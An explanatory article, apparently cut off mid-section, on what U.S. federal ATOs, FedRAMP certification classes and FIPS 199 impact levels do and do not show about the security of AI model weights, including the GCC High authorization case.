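# What a U.S. federal authorization to operate says, and does not say, about the security of AI model weights

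## What are an authorization to operate and a FedRAMP certification?

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a decision by a senior U.S. federal official to let an information system run and to accept the risk of running it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is a government-wide program that assesses commercial cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the work. Its finding on a service was called a "FedRAMP authorization" until 2026 and is now called a "FedRAMP certification". An agency that wants to put its information into a commercial cloud service generally needs both a FedRAMP certification of the service and an ATO for the agency's own system that uses it.

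AI services are subject to the same process. According to the changelog in FedRAMP (2026), the program added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its list of prioritized AI services in September 2025. A company that has completed the process has good reason to mention it when asked about its security. But people who ask an AI developer about security often want to know specifically whether anyone could steal its models.

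Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A large model consists of billions or trillions of weights and a comparatively short program for running them. The weights are stored in files, which anyone with access can copy. A thief with enough hardware can run a stolen copy of a leading model without having paid for the research and training, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses the model, cut off the thief's access, or recover the copy. Weight security means protecting these files against theft and, in some discussions, against tampering as well.

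### The law behind an ATO

The legal requirements start with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Under FISMA, the U.S. Code section *Federal agency responsibilities* (2018) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting information that the agency collects or maintains, or that others collect or maintain on its behalf. The duty also covers information systems that a contractor runs for the agency. The protection must be in proportion to the harm that unauthorized access, disclosure, modification or destruction would cause. The same section requires agency heads to follow federal information security standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department.

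The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, turns the statute into instructions. The main one is Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016). It applies to every executive branch agency, though agencies need not apply it to national security systems, which have separate rules. In its Federal Register notice (2016), OMB described the July 2016 revision of the circular as a move away from treating security and privacy requirements as compliance exercises and towards a continuous, risk-based program. An ATO is likewise a judgement about risk by someone who wants to use a system, and a checklist is only part of what goes into it.

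The circular also supplies the standard definition of an ATO, which NIST reproduces in its glossary under *approval to operate*. An ATO is an "official management decision" by one or more senior federal officials to authorize an information system to operate. The officials explicitly accept the risk to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. Controls are protective measures of any kind, from encryption to background checks. Because an ATO applies to an information system, a company as such cannot have one, although people often talk as if it could.

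The authorizing official signs the ATO. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official*, again following the circular, describes a senior federal official or executive with the authority to take responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. Older NIST guidance, reprinted in the security vendor Tenable's *Security Authorization*, explicitly limited the role to federal employees, on the grounds that authorization is an "inherently federal responsibility." Vendors and private auditors therefore cannot issue an ATO. They supply evidence to the civil servant or political appointee who decides.

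NIST's Risk Management Framework, in its Special Publication 800-37, lays out the procedure that leads to the signature. The agency:

1. prepares, by settling who is responsible for what and how much risk it will tolerate;
2. categorizes the system by the harm that a failure of its security would do;
3. selects controls to match;
4. puts them in place;
5. has an assessor check whether they work as intended;
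6. submits the results to the authorizing official, who grants or refuses the ATO;
7. monitors the system for as long as it runs.

The second step matters a good deal for AI companies, because it fixes whose losses count, and it belongs to the agency.

### What FedRAMP adds

This procedure suits a system that an agency owns. It works badly for a commercial cloud service with many government customers, because each agency would have to examine the same data centers, software and staff procedures for itself. FedRAMP was created to spare agencies this duplicate work. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), OMB memorandum M-24-15, traces the program to a memorandum of 8 December 2011 by the Federal Chief Information Officer. It reports that by July 2024 agencies had reused existing authorizations hundreds of times across more than 300 cloud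 offerings.

Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, part of a defense bill. The Act placed FedRAMP in the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, and limited it to cloud services that process unclassified information. GSA's administrator has since delegated the authority to FedRAMP's director, according to a note beside FedRAMP's copy of the Act. The provisions expire on 23 December 2027 unless Congress extends them.

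Since 2022, the law has distinguished a FedRAMP authorization from an authorization to operate, though the names are easy to confuse. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a "FedRAMP authorization" is a certification that a cloud product or service has completed a FedRAMP authorization process or received a provisional authorization from the FedRAMP Board, a panel of officials from several agencies. The "authorization package" is the essential information that an agency can use to decide whether to authorize the operation of an information system. Congress took the meaning of "authorization to operate" from Circular A-130.

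The provider documents how it protects the service and usually hires an independent, FedRAMP-recognized assessor to test it. FedRAMP reviews the result and, if satisfied, lists the service on its public Marketplace. Agencies can then obtain the documentation and test results and use them in their own authorization decisions. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency head must check for an existing FedRAMP authorization before starting to grant a new one.

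M-24-15 replaced the 2011 FedRAMP memorandum and sets the terms on which agencies reuse security assessments of cloud services. It requires a FedRAMP authorization for cloud services that create, collect, process, store or maintain federal information on an agency's behalf, with exemptions that include search engines and social media. It states that an authorization "is not an endorsement of a product or service". An authorization means that someone has assessed the service's security and that agencies should presume the assessment adequate for their use.

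Under this "presumption of adequacy," an agency must presume that the security assessment in a service's FedRAMP authorization package is good enough to support the agency's own ATO at the same impact level (low, moderate or high, a rating of potential harm) or below. The agency can set the presumption aside only if it shows a "demonstrable need" for further security requirements, or finds the package wholly or substantially deficient. The presumption covers only the assessment, so I would not call it a government-wide approval. Young left agency heads' duties under FISMA intact and stated that an agency's authorizing official must still issue an authorization when reusing FedRAMP's materials. The official can accept the whole package as accurate and still decide that the agency should not take the risk of using the service for a particular purpose.

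Some of the confusion about names comes from the two main paths to FedRAMP authorization that M-24-15 describes. In the first, an agency assesses a service under FedRAMP's guidelines, the agency's authorizing official signs the authorization, and FedRAMP accepts the result for reuse. In the second, FedRAMP does the assessment and its director signs. Because a single agency's ATO could become the basis of a FedRAMP authorization, a vendor with an ATO could understandably think it had both. In its current definitions, FedRAMP (2026) treats the agency path as a legacy route, open only under its older set of requirements, and still reviews each case before granting certification.

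### From "authorization" to "certification"

On 13 January 2026, FedRAMP published a request for comment, RFC-0020, about confusion caused by the word "authorization". FedRAMP wrote that cloud providers frequently mistook a FedRAMP authorization for a government-wide ATO that let any agency start using their service immediately, and that federal employees often believed they could use any "authorized" service without their agency's oversight. Worst of all, it wrote, some agency security officials assumed that FedRAMP or other agencies were monitoring a service for them, and adopted it without reading the package. FedRAMP gave no figures for how common these problems were and acknowledged that the behavior might be limited. There is still some reason to believe its account, because FedRAMP runs the program and has little to gain from publicizing that people misunderstand it.

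FedRAMP's first proposal was not much simpler than what it would have replaced. It had two labels, "Certified" for services under the older requirements and "Validated" for those under the new ones, with six numbered levels each. Commenters objected that two labels would create new confusion, and FedRAMP agreed. In a notice of 25 February, FedRAMP (2026) settled on a single label, "FedRAMP Certified", and four classes, A to D, based on how much assurance information the provider supplies. It added that many comments had repeated the mistake of treating FedRAMP's assessment at a given impact level as an acceptance of risk for agency use at that level. FedRAMP has no authority to accept that risk on an agency's behalf.

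FedRAMP relabeled its Marketplace on 4 May and released the full rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, on 24 June. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, a guide for providers, says that far too many people inside and outside government had believed in a "blanket risk acceptance" that never existed. The rules took effect on 4 July and bind everyone in the program from 1 January 2027. They also move providers from Rev5, an older certification type based mainly on documented plans, to 20x, a newer type based mainly on measured results. Applications for new Rev5 certifications close on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

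The new name does not change a service's legal standing. A FedRAMP Certified service still counts as "FedRAMP authorized" wherever a statute or regulation requires that status, so vendor announcements from 2025 and late 2026 may describe the same status in different words. The new vocabulary has not cleared up every misunderstanding. Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* explains the name change correctly but describes the classes as levels of security that the service provides, a reading FedRAMP had already rejected in its January proposal and February notice.

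FedRAMP now tells agencies never to create a standalone ATO for a cloud service offering, its term for the specific packaged service that it certifies. Agencies should instead authorize their own information system and treat the cloud service as an external component. For example, if a benefits agency wants its staff to draft letters with a certified chatbot, it authorizes its letter-drafting system. As part of that authorization, it decides what information staff may enter, how they log on, which records the agency keeps and which of the chatbot's integrations to turn on. Another agency could review the same chatbot and the same package and reasonably decide not to use it.

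| Document | Who issues it | For what object | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate (ATO) | An agency's authorizing official, who is a senior federal official | An agency's information system, including its use of any outside cloud service | That the system may run, and that the agency accepts the risk |
| FedRAMP certification | FedRAMP, within GSA | One cloud service offering | That the service has met FedRAMP's requirements, so that agencies can reuse the assessment in their own decisions |

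"Certification" is arguably a better word than "authorization", but in ordinary speech it suggests that an expert has vouched for a thing's quality. Here it means that one service has met FedRAMP's requirements, which include many security measures and some administrative rules. One such rule requires providers to read the security inboxes that FedRAMP uses for emergencies. FedRAMP introduced it after urgent messages about vulnerable Cisco equipment failed to reach providers, and tested compliance in July 2026. Providers responded for 652 services. FedRAMP began the process of revoking the certifications of ten others, whose providers had not responded even after repeated emails and appeals through their agency customers. Losing a certification in this way is little evidence of how well a service resists intruders, and holding one is no direct evidence about the company's other products or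 systems.

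## What does the signing official assert?

Before a benefits agency can run a letter-drafting system built around a certified chatbot, an authorizing official must sign for that system. The official does this in the Authorize step, the sixth of seven in NIST's procedure. According to *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-37, revised in 2018), the step exists to provide accountability. A senior official must determine whether the risk of operating the system is acceptable and answer for that judgement.

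### From the package to the decision

The official works from an authorization package. The security plan describes what the system needs to protect and which controls do so, including planned controls that the agency has not yet installed. The assessment report records whether the assessor found those controls correctly implemented, working as intended and producing the desired result. The plan of action and milestones (POA&M) lists weaknesses that the system's owner intends to repair, with the tasks, resources and completion date. The rest of the package is an executive summary and the privacy equivalents of the security plan and assessment report.

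NIST makes it hard for an owner to remove unfavorable findings from the assessment report. If the owner repairs a weakness before the authorization decision, the assessors test the control again and add the new result, but they leave the original finding in the report. An owner who disputes a finding can attach a rebuttal but cannot change the finding.

The POA&M may omit known weaknesses. If the official accepts a weakness as residual risk (the risk that remains after the security measures are in place), it stays in the assessment report but needs no entry in the POA&M. Someone who saw only a short POA&M could not tell whether the system had few weaknesses or the official had accepted many of them.

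The official uses the package to determine the risk, in consultation with the agency's senior information security officer. Whoever oversees risk across the agency may contribute facts that the assessor of a single system would lack, such as how badly a program needs the system or which other systems depend on it. The official then chooses a response to each risk, and may require some weaknesses to be fixed before the system goes live, schedule later fixes for others in the POA&M, and accept the rest. Nobody else in the agency can accept risk, and the official cannot delegate the task. NIST adds that some risk remains whatever the response.

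Finally, the official grants or refuses the authorization. A grant comes with terms and conditions and usually an expiry date. The official might cap the number of users, require extra logging or switch off some functions. NIST allows a short authorization for testing a system in live use before all its controls are fully in place. If an agency monitors a system closely enough, the official can drop the expiry date and review the risk on a schedule instead. The official can rescind an authorization, for example if the owner breaks its terms.

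### A decision letter

The letter that conveys all this can be short. The IRS's *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment* is a template with blanks for the agency, the official and the application. In its main sentence, the official says they have reviewed the results of a security assessment and judges that the risk to the agency's operations, its assets or individuals "resulting from the operation of" the application "is acceptable".

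The authorizing official writes the authorization in the first person to the application's owner, and both sign it. The template has no signature line for a vendor or an assessor. The official also attests to the assessment results, including any problems the assessors found.

The official's assertion covers one named application "in its existing environment". NIST's examples of changes that may call for a new review include a move to a new facility, a new operating system and a change in the types of information the system handles.

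"Acceptable" is the word most likely to mislead an outsider, because it sounds like a rating of the system's security. NIST tells officials that balancing security and privacy against "mission and business needs" is paramount. Two officials could therefore read the same package, agree about every weakness in the system, and still reach different decisions because one runs a program that can't be delayed. The signature shows that an official thought the system was worth its risk, but not how large that risk was.

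The rest of the IRS template is written on the assumption that the application has weaknesses. The official commits to entering the risks from the assessment report in the agency's records and in the POA&M, updating them at least quarterly, and resolving them "in a timely manner". The template sets no deadline for any particular repair, and the authorization lasts three years.

An ATO can thus be sound even when known weaknesses remain unfixed. Suppose assessors find that the benefits agency's new system raises no alarm when someone uses an administrator's account at an unusual hour, and that the repair will take six months. Meanwhile, claimants are waiting weeks for letters that the system could help staff write in a day. Refusing authorization would avoid the security risk but keep claimants waiting, so the official might reasonably authorize the system for a year, limit it to fifty staff,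 keep medical records out of it and require the repair by a fixed date.

A refusal is more informative than a grant. According to NIST, failure to receive an authorization means that the controls have significant deficiencies. A grant does not mean that the controls are free of them, because NIST expects officials, when they report their decisions, to also report exploitable weaknesses that pose significant risk. An outsider can infer from a grant that somebody tested the controls and that a named official reviewed the results and was willing to answer for them, but not that the system is hard to break into.

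### What an agency must presume about a cloud service

For a commercial cloud service, the authorizing official relies heavily on an assessment that someone else arranged. Under the U.S. Code, the "assessment of security controls and materials" in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate". This presumption governs how far the official may question the assessment.

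The presumption therefore concerns the assessment, not the safety of the service. A thorough assessment can still find that the service has serious security weaknesses.

OMB's wording in M-24-15 is looser, but the presumption is better read as applying to the assessment in the package than to the service itself. Where the memorandum sets out how the presumption works, it cites the statute and refers to that assessment. It also assigns the two risk judgements to different people. Agency authorizing officials determine what risk is acceptable for their agency, and FedRAMP's director determines what risk is acceptable for something to carry the FedRAMP label. A busy official could still take the broader reading from one sentence in the text that FedRAMP publishes, which describes a service's "security posture" as assessed and "presumptively adequate for use by Federal agencies".

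The presumption lasts only while the provider keeps up its continuous monitoring. M-24-15 also lets an agency set the presumption aside for some needs, such as a legal requirement that applies to the agency's particular use.

Under a preview of the rules for agencies, published by FedRAMP (2026) in May, an agency must base its own authorization on the existing package, follow the provider's guide to secure configuration, and check each later report from the provider against the risk it agreed to tolerate. The agency may ask general questions about the package. If it requests information beyond what FedRAMP requires, it must notify FedRAMP, and only the agency head or a delegate can approve extra security requirements. These rules deliberately make it considerably easier to accept a package than to investigate beyond what it contains, so a poor package can spread through the government along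 with the good ones.

### The GCC High case

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a suite of Office 365 services for sensitive government data. In March 2026 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had authorized GCC High even though FedRAMP's reviewers had recorded serious doubts about the evidence. ProPublica based its report on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

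An assessor hired by Microsoft evaluated the service, and the Justice Department did its own evaluation. Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, authorized the service in early 2020, and the package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and how Microsoft encrypted it along the way. Microsoft replied that diagramming every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy. A former reviewer told ProPublica that it left out where the data was encrypted and decrypted as it moved.

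Microsoft and former FedRAMP staff still disagree about why this went on for years. John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison with FedRAMP, said the company had no standard to follow for the diagrams. Former members of the FedRAMP team said they had given Microsoft a template, and that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail. The former reviewer also said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, had privately admitted they could not get the information for a proper assessment. Kratos said it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. The claim about the two firms rests on an anonymous account, so it deserves less weight than the written record.

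In October 2023 Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review after 480 hours of staff time and 18 technical sessions. He wrote to Microsoft that "we still lack visibility into the security gaps" and that the company would have to start over if it still wanted an authorization. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor, and Rogers supported him.

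Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's permanent director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and tried to examine the evidence, but got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. One member called the package "a pile of shit". In its written summary, the team reported "issues that are fundamental" to risk management, including problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them promptly. It also reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

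The same summary gave a reason to approve the service anyway: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." The team thought it was "better value" to authorize the service with conditions for continued government oversight. FedRAMP granted the authorization on 26 December 2024. In an attached cover report, it described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and urged agencies to review the package carefully and put their questions to Microsoft.

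Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied "comprehensive documentation" throughout, had fixed problems where possible and had met the conditions of the authorization, but had never received the team's critical findings. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning". Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. In a statement from the company, she stood by her evaluation, and Microsoft denied any connection between her hiring and the authorization. The Justice Department declined to answer questions. GSA did not answer written questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had undergone significant reforms since 2020 and that its role is to make sure agencies have enough information to decide, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough".

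That is a more modest job than the one in M-24-15, which in FedRAMP's copy says that FedRAMP "must be an expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. The package did badly even by GSA's standard, because the reviewers had written that its gaps "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". Microsoft, in its account of the authorization, also says that the agencies make the final decision to accept the risk. Yet ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, and that other agencies had taken the Justice Department's authorization as a signal that GCC High met federal standards.

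The reviewers concluded that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, not that it was insecure. One case does not show how often this happens, and ProPublica noted that authorizations with conditions were not unusual, but that reaching one in these circumstances was. One case is enough, however, to refute the assumption that a FedRAMP authorization means the reviewers were confident in the service's security. The team's reason for approving the service is one that an authorizing official could properly give for a system an agency already depends on, but it is harder to justify for FedRAMP, because other agencies must presume its packages adequate. An agency could have overcome that presumption by finding this package substantially deficient, but it would have had to do the work that FedRAMP had been unable to finish.

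In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain the cloud systems, including GCC High. The department bars non-U.S. citizens from assisting with its IT maintenance unless it grants a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that the written security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, though it said it had told officials about them before 2020. The plan therefore gave an incomplete account of who could reach the systems from the inside, which matters to anyone worried about theft. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

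### Does risk to "the Nation" include stolen weights?

By definition, an official who signs an ATO accepts risk to "other organizations, and the Nation" as well as to the agency. Someone could cite this definition to defend the use of ATOs as evidence of weight security. The theft of a leading model's weights could do damage well beyond the company that trained it. On this argument, an official who has accepted the risk to the nation must have considered that damage and found the risk tolerable.

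Some of NIST's definitions support the argument that an authorization covers model weights. "Impact" includes effects on U.S. national security interests. "Information security risk" covers unauthorized access to information or systems, without specifying whose. If the developer keeps its weights on the servers that provide the service, the weights would seem to qualify as such information.

But the phrase about the nation only lists who might suffer harm, and other words limit the source of that harm to the operation of the system. NIST has the official judge risk "based on the operation of a system", and defines a risk assessment as identifying risks "resulting from the operation of a system". CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, uses the same formula in its instructions and has its chief information officer judge the risk. The IRS template also ties the risk to the operation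 of the application, and mentions neither other organizations nor the nation.

The authorizing official is therefore accepting only the risk that the agency adds by turning its system on. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to steal the weights of the chatbot developer's newest model, which the developer keeps on its research computers. The risk of that theft would be almost the same if the official refused to sign and the benefits agency never used a chatbot to draft letters. It is a risk of the developer's business, so the official has no reason to accept it on the nation's behalf.

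NIST's 2018 framework describes an "authorization to use" for shared services, which an agency can issue when it relies on another organization's authorization package. The agency's official then accepts the risk of using the service "with respect to the customer's information". That information is what the agency stores in the service or sends through it, such as claimants' names and draft letters. It does not include the developer's weights, even when they are on the same machine.

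The argument is stronger where the government's use creates a new copy of the weights. If a developer installs its model on servers that an agency runs, the weights can be stolen from one more place. A theft from those servers would result from the operation of the agency's system, so an official could properly weigh the harm to the nation. Whether the official did so would depend on the risk assessment for that system, since NIST's general procedure does not single out model weights.

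Even an official who had considered the theft of that copy would only have accepted the risk. The signature would not show whether the official did so because the servers were very well protected, because the agency urgently needed the model, or because too many offices already relied on it to turn it off.

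## Whose losses do low, moderate and high measure?

Outsiders seldom see an authorizing official's reasoning. They are more likely to see "low", "moderate" or "high" next to the name of a cloud service. These ratings come from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, which agencies must use to rate their unclassified information and their systems, other than national security systems. The ratings describe how much harm a security failure could do, although "FedRAMP High" in particular sounds like a mark of strong security. The agency judges that harm mainly from its own point of view.

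### How FIPS 199 works

FIPS 199 has three security objectives. Confidentiality is lost when someone discloses information without authorization, integrity when someone changes or destroys it without authorization, and availability when people cannot reach the information or system they need. Stealing model weights is therefore a loss of confidentiality, and tampering with them is a loss of integrity.

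For each objective, the agency considers what a failure could do to "organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals" and chooses a level.

| Level | Expected adverse effect | The agency's work | Assets and money | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | It can perform its primary functions, but noticeably less well | Minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | It can perform its primary functions, but significantly less well | Significant damage or loss | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury |
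| High | Severe or catastrophic | It cannot perform one or more primary functions | Major damage or loss | Severe or catastrophic harm, involving death or life-threatening injury |

These effects are examples, and any one of them can justify the level. The definitions contain no dollar figures, so the same loss might be minor for the Defense Department and major for a small commission.

*Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004), a NIST bulletin introducing the standard, explains that the ratings help agencies identify and prioritize their most important information and systems. The ratings do not measure how likely a failure is, so an agency has to combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities to judge risk.

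The agency writes the result for each type of information as a security category, or SC:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Most systems hold several types of information, and a system's rating for each objective is the highest among those types. A second standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then reduces the three ratings to one by taking the highest again. A system rated high on any objective is therefore high-impact, and only a system rated low on all three is low-impact. NIST justifies this rule by saying that a failure of one objective usually affects the others. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password to read files can often alter or delete them too. The overall level determines which control baseline (a standard list of security measures)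 the agency must start from.

### Two agencies with the same chatbot

Suppose the benefits agency is rating its letter-drafting system, which sends claimants' records to a certified chatbot. The agency can start from *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008), which suggests ratings for many kinds of federal information. These ratings are old but still in use. NIST deliberately left new ratings out of its working draft of a replacement, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), and in April NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) listed the 2008 edition among newly released datasets.

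For the facts that decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit, such as a date of death or proof of a disability, Stine and colleagues suggest a moderate impact level for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Disclosure would probably violate the Privacy Act and could help people commit fraud. Altered records could lead the agency to make wrong decisions about many people's benefits. The agency accepts the moderate level for confidentiality and integrity.

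Availability is different. The suggested rating reflects the delays that could follow if a very large database failed, but the guide also notes that decisions about benefits can generally tolerate reasonable delays. The letter-drafting system is not the database. If the chatbot fails for a day, the records are still safe elsewhere and staff can write the letters themselves. The agency therefore lowers this rating:

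SC (letter-drafting system) = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

The highest of the three is moderate, so this is a moderate-impact system.

A second agency buys the same service, running on the same servers with the same weights, and uses it only to draft text for public web pages. Stine and colleagues suggest low on all three objectives for information that an agency publishes officially. That is not automatic. In one of NIST's examples, an organization gives the public information on its web server a moderate rating for integrity and availability. But the second agency's chatbot does not run the website. Staff check each draft before publishing it, and can rewrite a draft that goes missing. Information meant for the public may have no confidentiality to lose, in which case the agency can mark that objective "not applicable", but a whole system cannot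 rate below low because its own workings need some protection. The result is:

SC (web-drafting system) = {(confidentiality, low), (integrity, low), (availability, low)}

Both systems use the same weights, so a thief would copy the same files from the same servers and could do the same things with them. If the harm from that theft counted towards the ratings, it would set a minimum for both systems, and the second agency could not properly rate its system low. Both agencies can be right because each is rating what it and the people it serves stand to lose. The benefits agency's "moderate" rating is based on claimants' records and would be the same if the chatbot's weights were worthless.

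NIST tells agencies to apply the definitions in the context of "the overall national interest", so an agency can count harm to others as well as to itself. A benefits agency, for example, can count the disruption that a leak of its records would cause to other agencies' programs. But as with the risk that an authorizing official accepts, this wording widens only the list of who might be harmed. The agency is still rating a loss of the information in its own system, and the developer's weights are outside that system, in a product that the agency reaches over the internet.

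If the developer installed the model on the agency's own servers, the weights would be inside the system, but the agency still might not rate them separately. NIST lets agencies skip rating programs because it assumes that the ratings of the information those programs process already capture the worst case. Agencies must protect system information, such as password files and cryptographic keys, at a level in keeping with the most sensitive user information on the system. Whether the agency treated the weights as part of a program or as system information, their rating would follow from the agency's records.

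Agencies have some room for judgement. In another of the standard's examples, the managers of a power plant raise the confidentiality rating of its control system from low to moderate because an intruder might learn how the system works. An agency that hosted a model could do the same. It could also treat the weights as a company's trade secret, for which Stine and colleagues generally suggest a moderate confidentiality rating, noting that laws prohibit unauthorized disclosure. Even the web-drafting system would then be rated moderate, though usually because of the agency's legal duty to the company rather than what a thief might do with the model.

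### What if a developer rated its own weights?

Nothing in the federal process requires a developer to apply FIPS 199 to its weights. The standard binds agencies, but private companies that make up critical infrastructure "may consider" using it. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, the rules for federal systems do not usually apply to a commercial cloud service itself. The exceptions are services that the government builds or that a provider operates on the government's behalf under an explicit contract.

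The method would still work for model weights, because an organization can define its own types of information, and a developer could define one for the weights of its most capable model. The developer might well rate integrity as high, since a hidden flaw planted in the weights could affect every customer. The availability rating would depend largely on whether the developer had good backups.

Confidentiality is harder to rate. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer could keep serving its customers. The financial loss might be major if the thief sold access at a lower price, but smaller if the developer was about to release a better model. A developer that counted only its own losses could honestly rate confidentiality moderate. A developer that lets anyone download its weights would mark it "not applicable".

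Counting harm to the public could change the rating. If a stolen model could help criminals shut down hospital computers, and patients could die as a result, the rating would be high even if the theft barely affected the developer's revenue. The word "individuals" in FIPS 199 is broad enough to include those patients, but the developer would have to decide to include them. A rating that excluded them would leave out much of the reason outsiders care about weight security.

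Even a rating that counted the public's losses would be high both for a model that could help someone kill one person and for one that could help someone kill thousands. The rating also would not show how well the developer protected either model, since a developer could correctly rate its weights high and still keep them on a badly secured server.

### What do the certification classes measure?

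FedRAMP used to label the cloud services it assessed as low, moderate or high. It now uses certification classes instead, which it defines as ranging from minimal assurance at Class A to significant assurance at Class D. "Assurance" here means evidence, specifically the amount, frequency and quality of the information a provider gives agencies about its security.

The classes loosely match the old labels. The following table combines FedRAMP's guide for businesses with its advice on where each class of evidence is adequate.

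| Class | Closest earlier label | Agency systems for which the evidence is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ready | Pilots, testing and uses with extremely low risk |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with extra safeguards |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with extra safeguards |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level |

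Class A is meant to be temporary. Under the plan in FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026), a provider can start from a SOC 2 Type II report, a common private-sector audit of a company's controls. The provider then has two years to schedule an assessment for a higher class. FedRAMP acknowledged concerns about the quality of these audits, but wanted agencies to be able to try a service before anyone paid for a full assessment.

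The match with impact levels is loose for two reasons. Providers can adjust the controls in a baseline, so two services that started from the same list may not have the same protections. Agencies can also use a service in a system with a higher or lower rating if they add safeguards or limit the information that reaches the service. A veterans' hospital might use a Class B service to publish cafeteria menus but keep it away from the patient records that make the hospital's system high-impact. In its January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP wrote that agencies regularly reuse its materials at higher or lower levels, and strongly encouraged them to do so.

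FedRAMP says its classes show the level of assurance, "not the level of security or protection provided". It explains that many services with world-class security programs choose only Class A or B because supplying more evidence is expensive and they want to keep government prices in line with commercial ones. Two companies could guard their servers equally well and end up in different classes because only one was willing to send agencies detailed monitoring reports.

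This disclaimer is slightly too strong. On the same page, FedRAMP tells agencies that they can use the classes to quickly gauge how much a provider has generally invested in security capabilities. The classes also loosely follow the control baselines, which become more demanding as the impact level rises. Agencies can therefore reasonably treat a higher class as weak evidence of more security work on that service. It is much less reasonable to infer poor security from a lower class, or to rank two developers by their classes.

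In FIPS 199, "high" describes the impact of a failure on an agency. "FedRAMP High" leaves out the word "impact", so it is easy to misread. Next to the name of a product, "high" seems to describe the product's security. Similarly, a building inspector's "high hazard" rating describes the danger in a warehouse, not the quality of its sprinklers, even though the rating may oblige the owner to install more of them.

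FedRAMP has not always kept the two ideas separate in its own publications. Its July 2026 list of providers that had ignored its emails has entries such as "Class C (Moderate)" in a column headed "Impact Level". The guide for businesses warns that classes are not a product's "security level", but labels Class D "High Assurance". That label is accurate in FedRAMP's sense of "assurance", but many buyers will not know what FedRAMP means by the word.

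For now, Class D, the highest class, also depends on Rev5, the older certification type that relies mainly on documented plans. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under 20x on 2 November 2026 and was still developing a pilot for Class D. A developer that advertises "FedRAMP High" today is therefore almost certainly relying on a Rev5 assessment.

FedRAMP's incident reporting rules also put the government's losses first. FedRAMP defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, meaning what agencies and their users supply to the service. An intruder who broke into a chatbot's servers to steal the model weights would probably endanger that data too, so the provider would have to report the break-in. But if a thief copied the same weights from a research computer that held no agency data, the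 theft would not meet the definition.

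## Which parts of an AI company are assessed?

An AI developer keeps model weights on the large clusters of specialized computers where it trains models, in storage for copies saved at intervals during training, on the systems where it tests new models before release, and on the servers that run finished models for customers. A FedRAMP assessment covers only the parts of the company that are relevant to agencies' data. The developer decides which parts those are, under FedRAMP's Minimum Assessment Scope rule.

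### The scope rule

The main requirement in FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) is that a provider must identify a set of information resources for assessment. The set must include every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the federal customer data that the service handles. This set is defined as the cloud service offering, so the rule determines both what the assessor examines and what FedRAMP certifies.

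FedRAMP defines most of the important words:

- "Information resource" covers staff, equipment, money and information technology, along with policies, procedures and code. An engineer who can log in to a chatbot's servers counts as one.
- "Handle" covers any possible action taken with information, including viewing, transmitting and deleting it. A server that holds an agency's question for a second while the model answers it is handling that question.
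- "Federal customer data", which agencies and their users supply, leaves out account information, usage statistics and similar records that the provider generates. It only ever means data that a federal agency owns.
- "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context".

A commercial model's weights are not federal customer data, because the developer produced and owns them. They can still be in scope as an information resource, but only if they handle an agency's data or could affect it.

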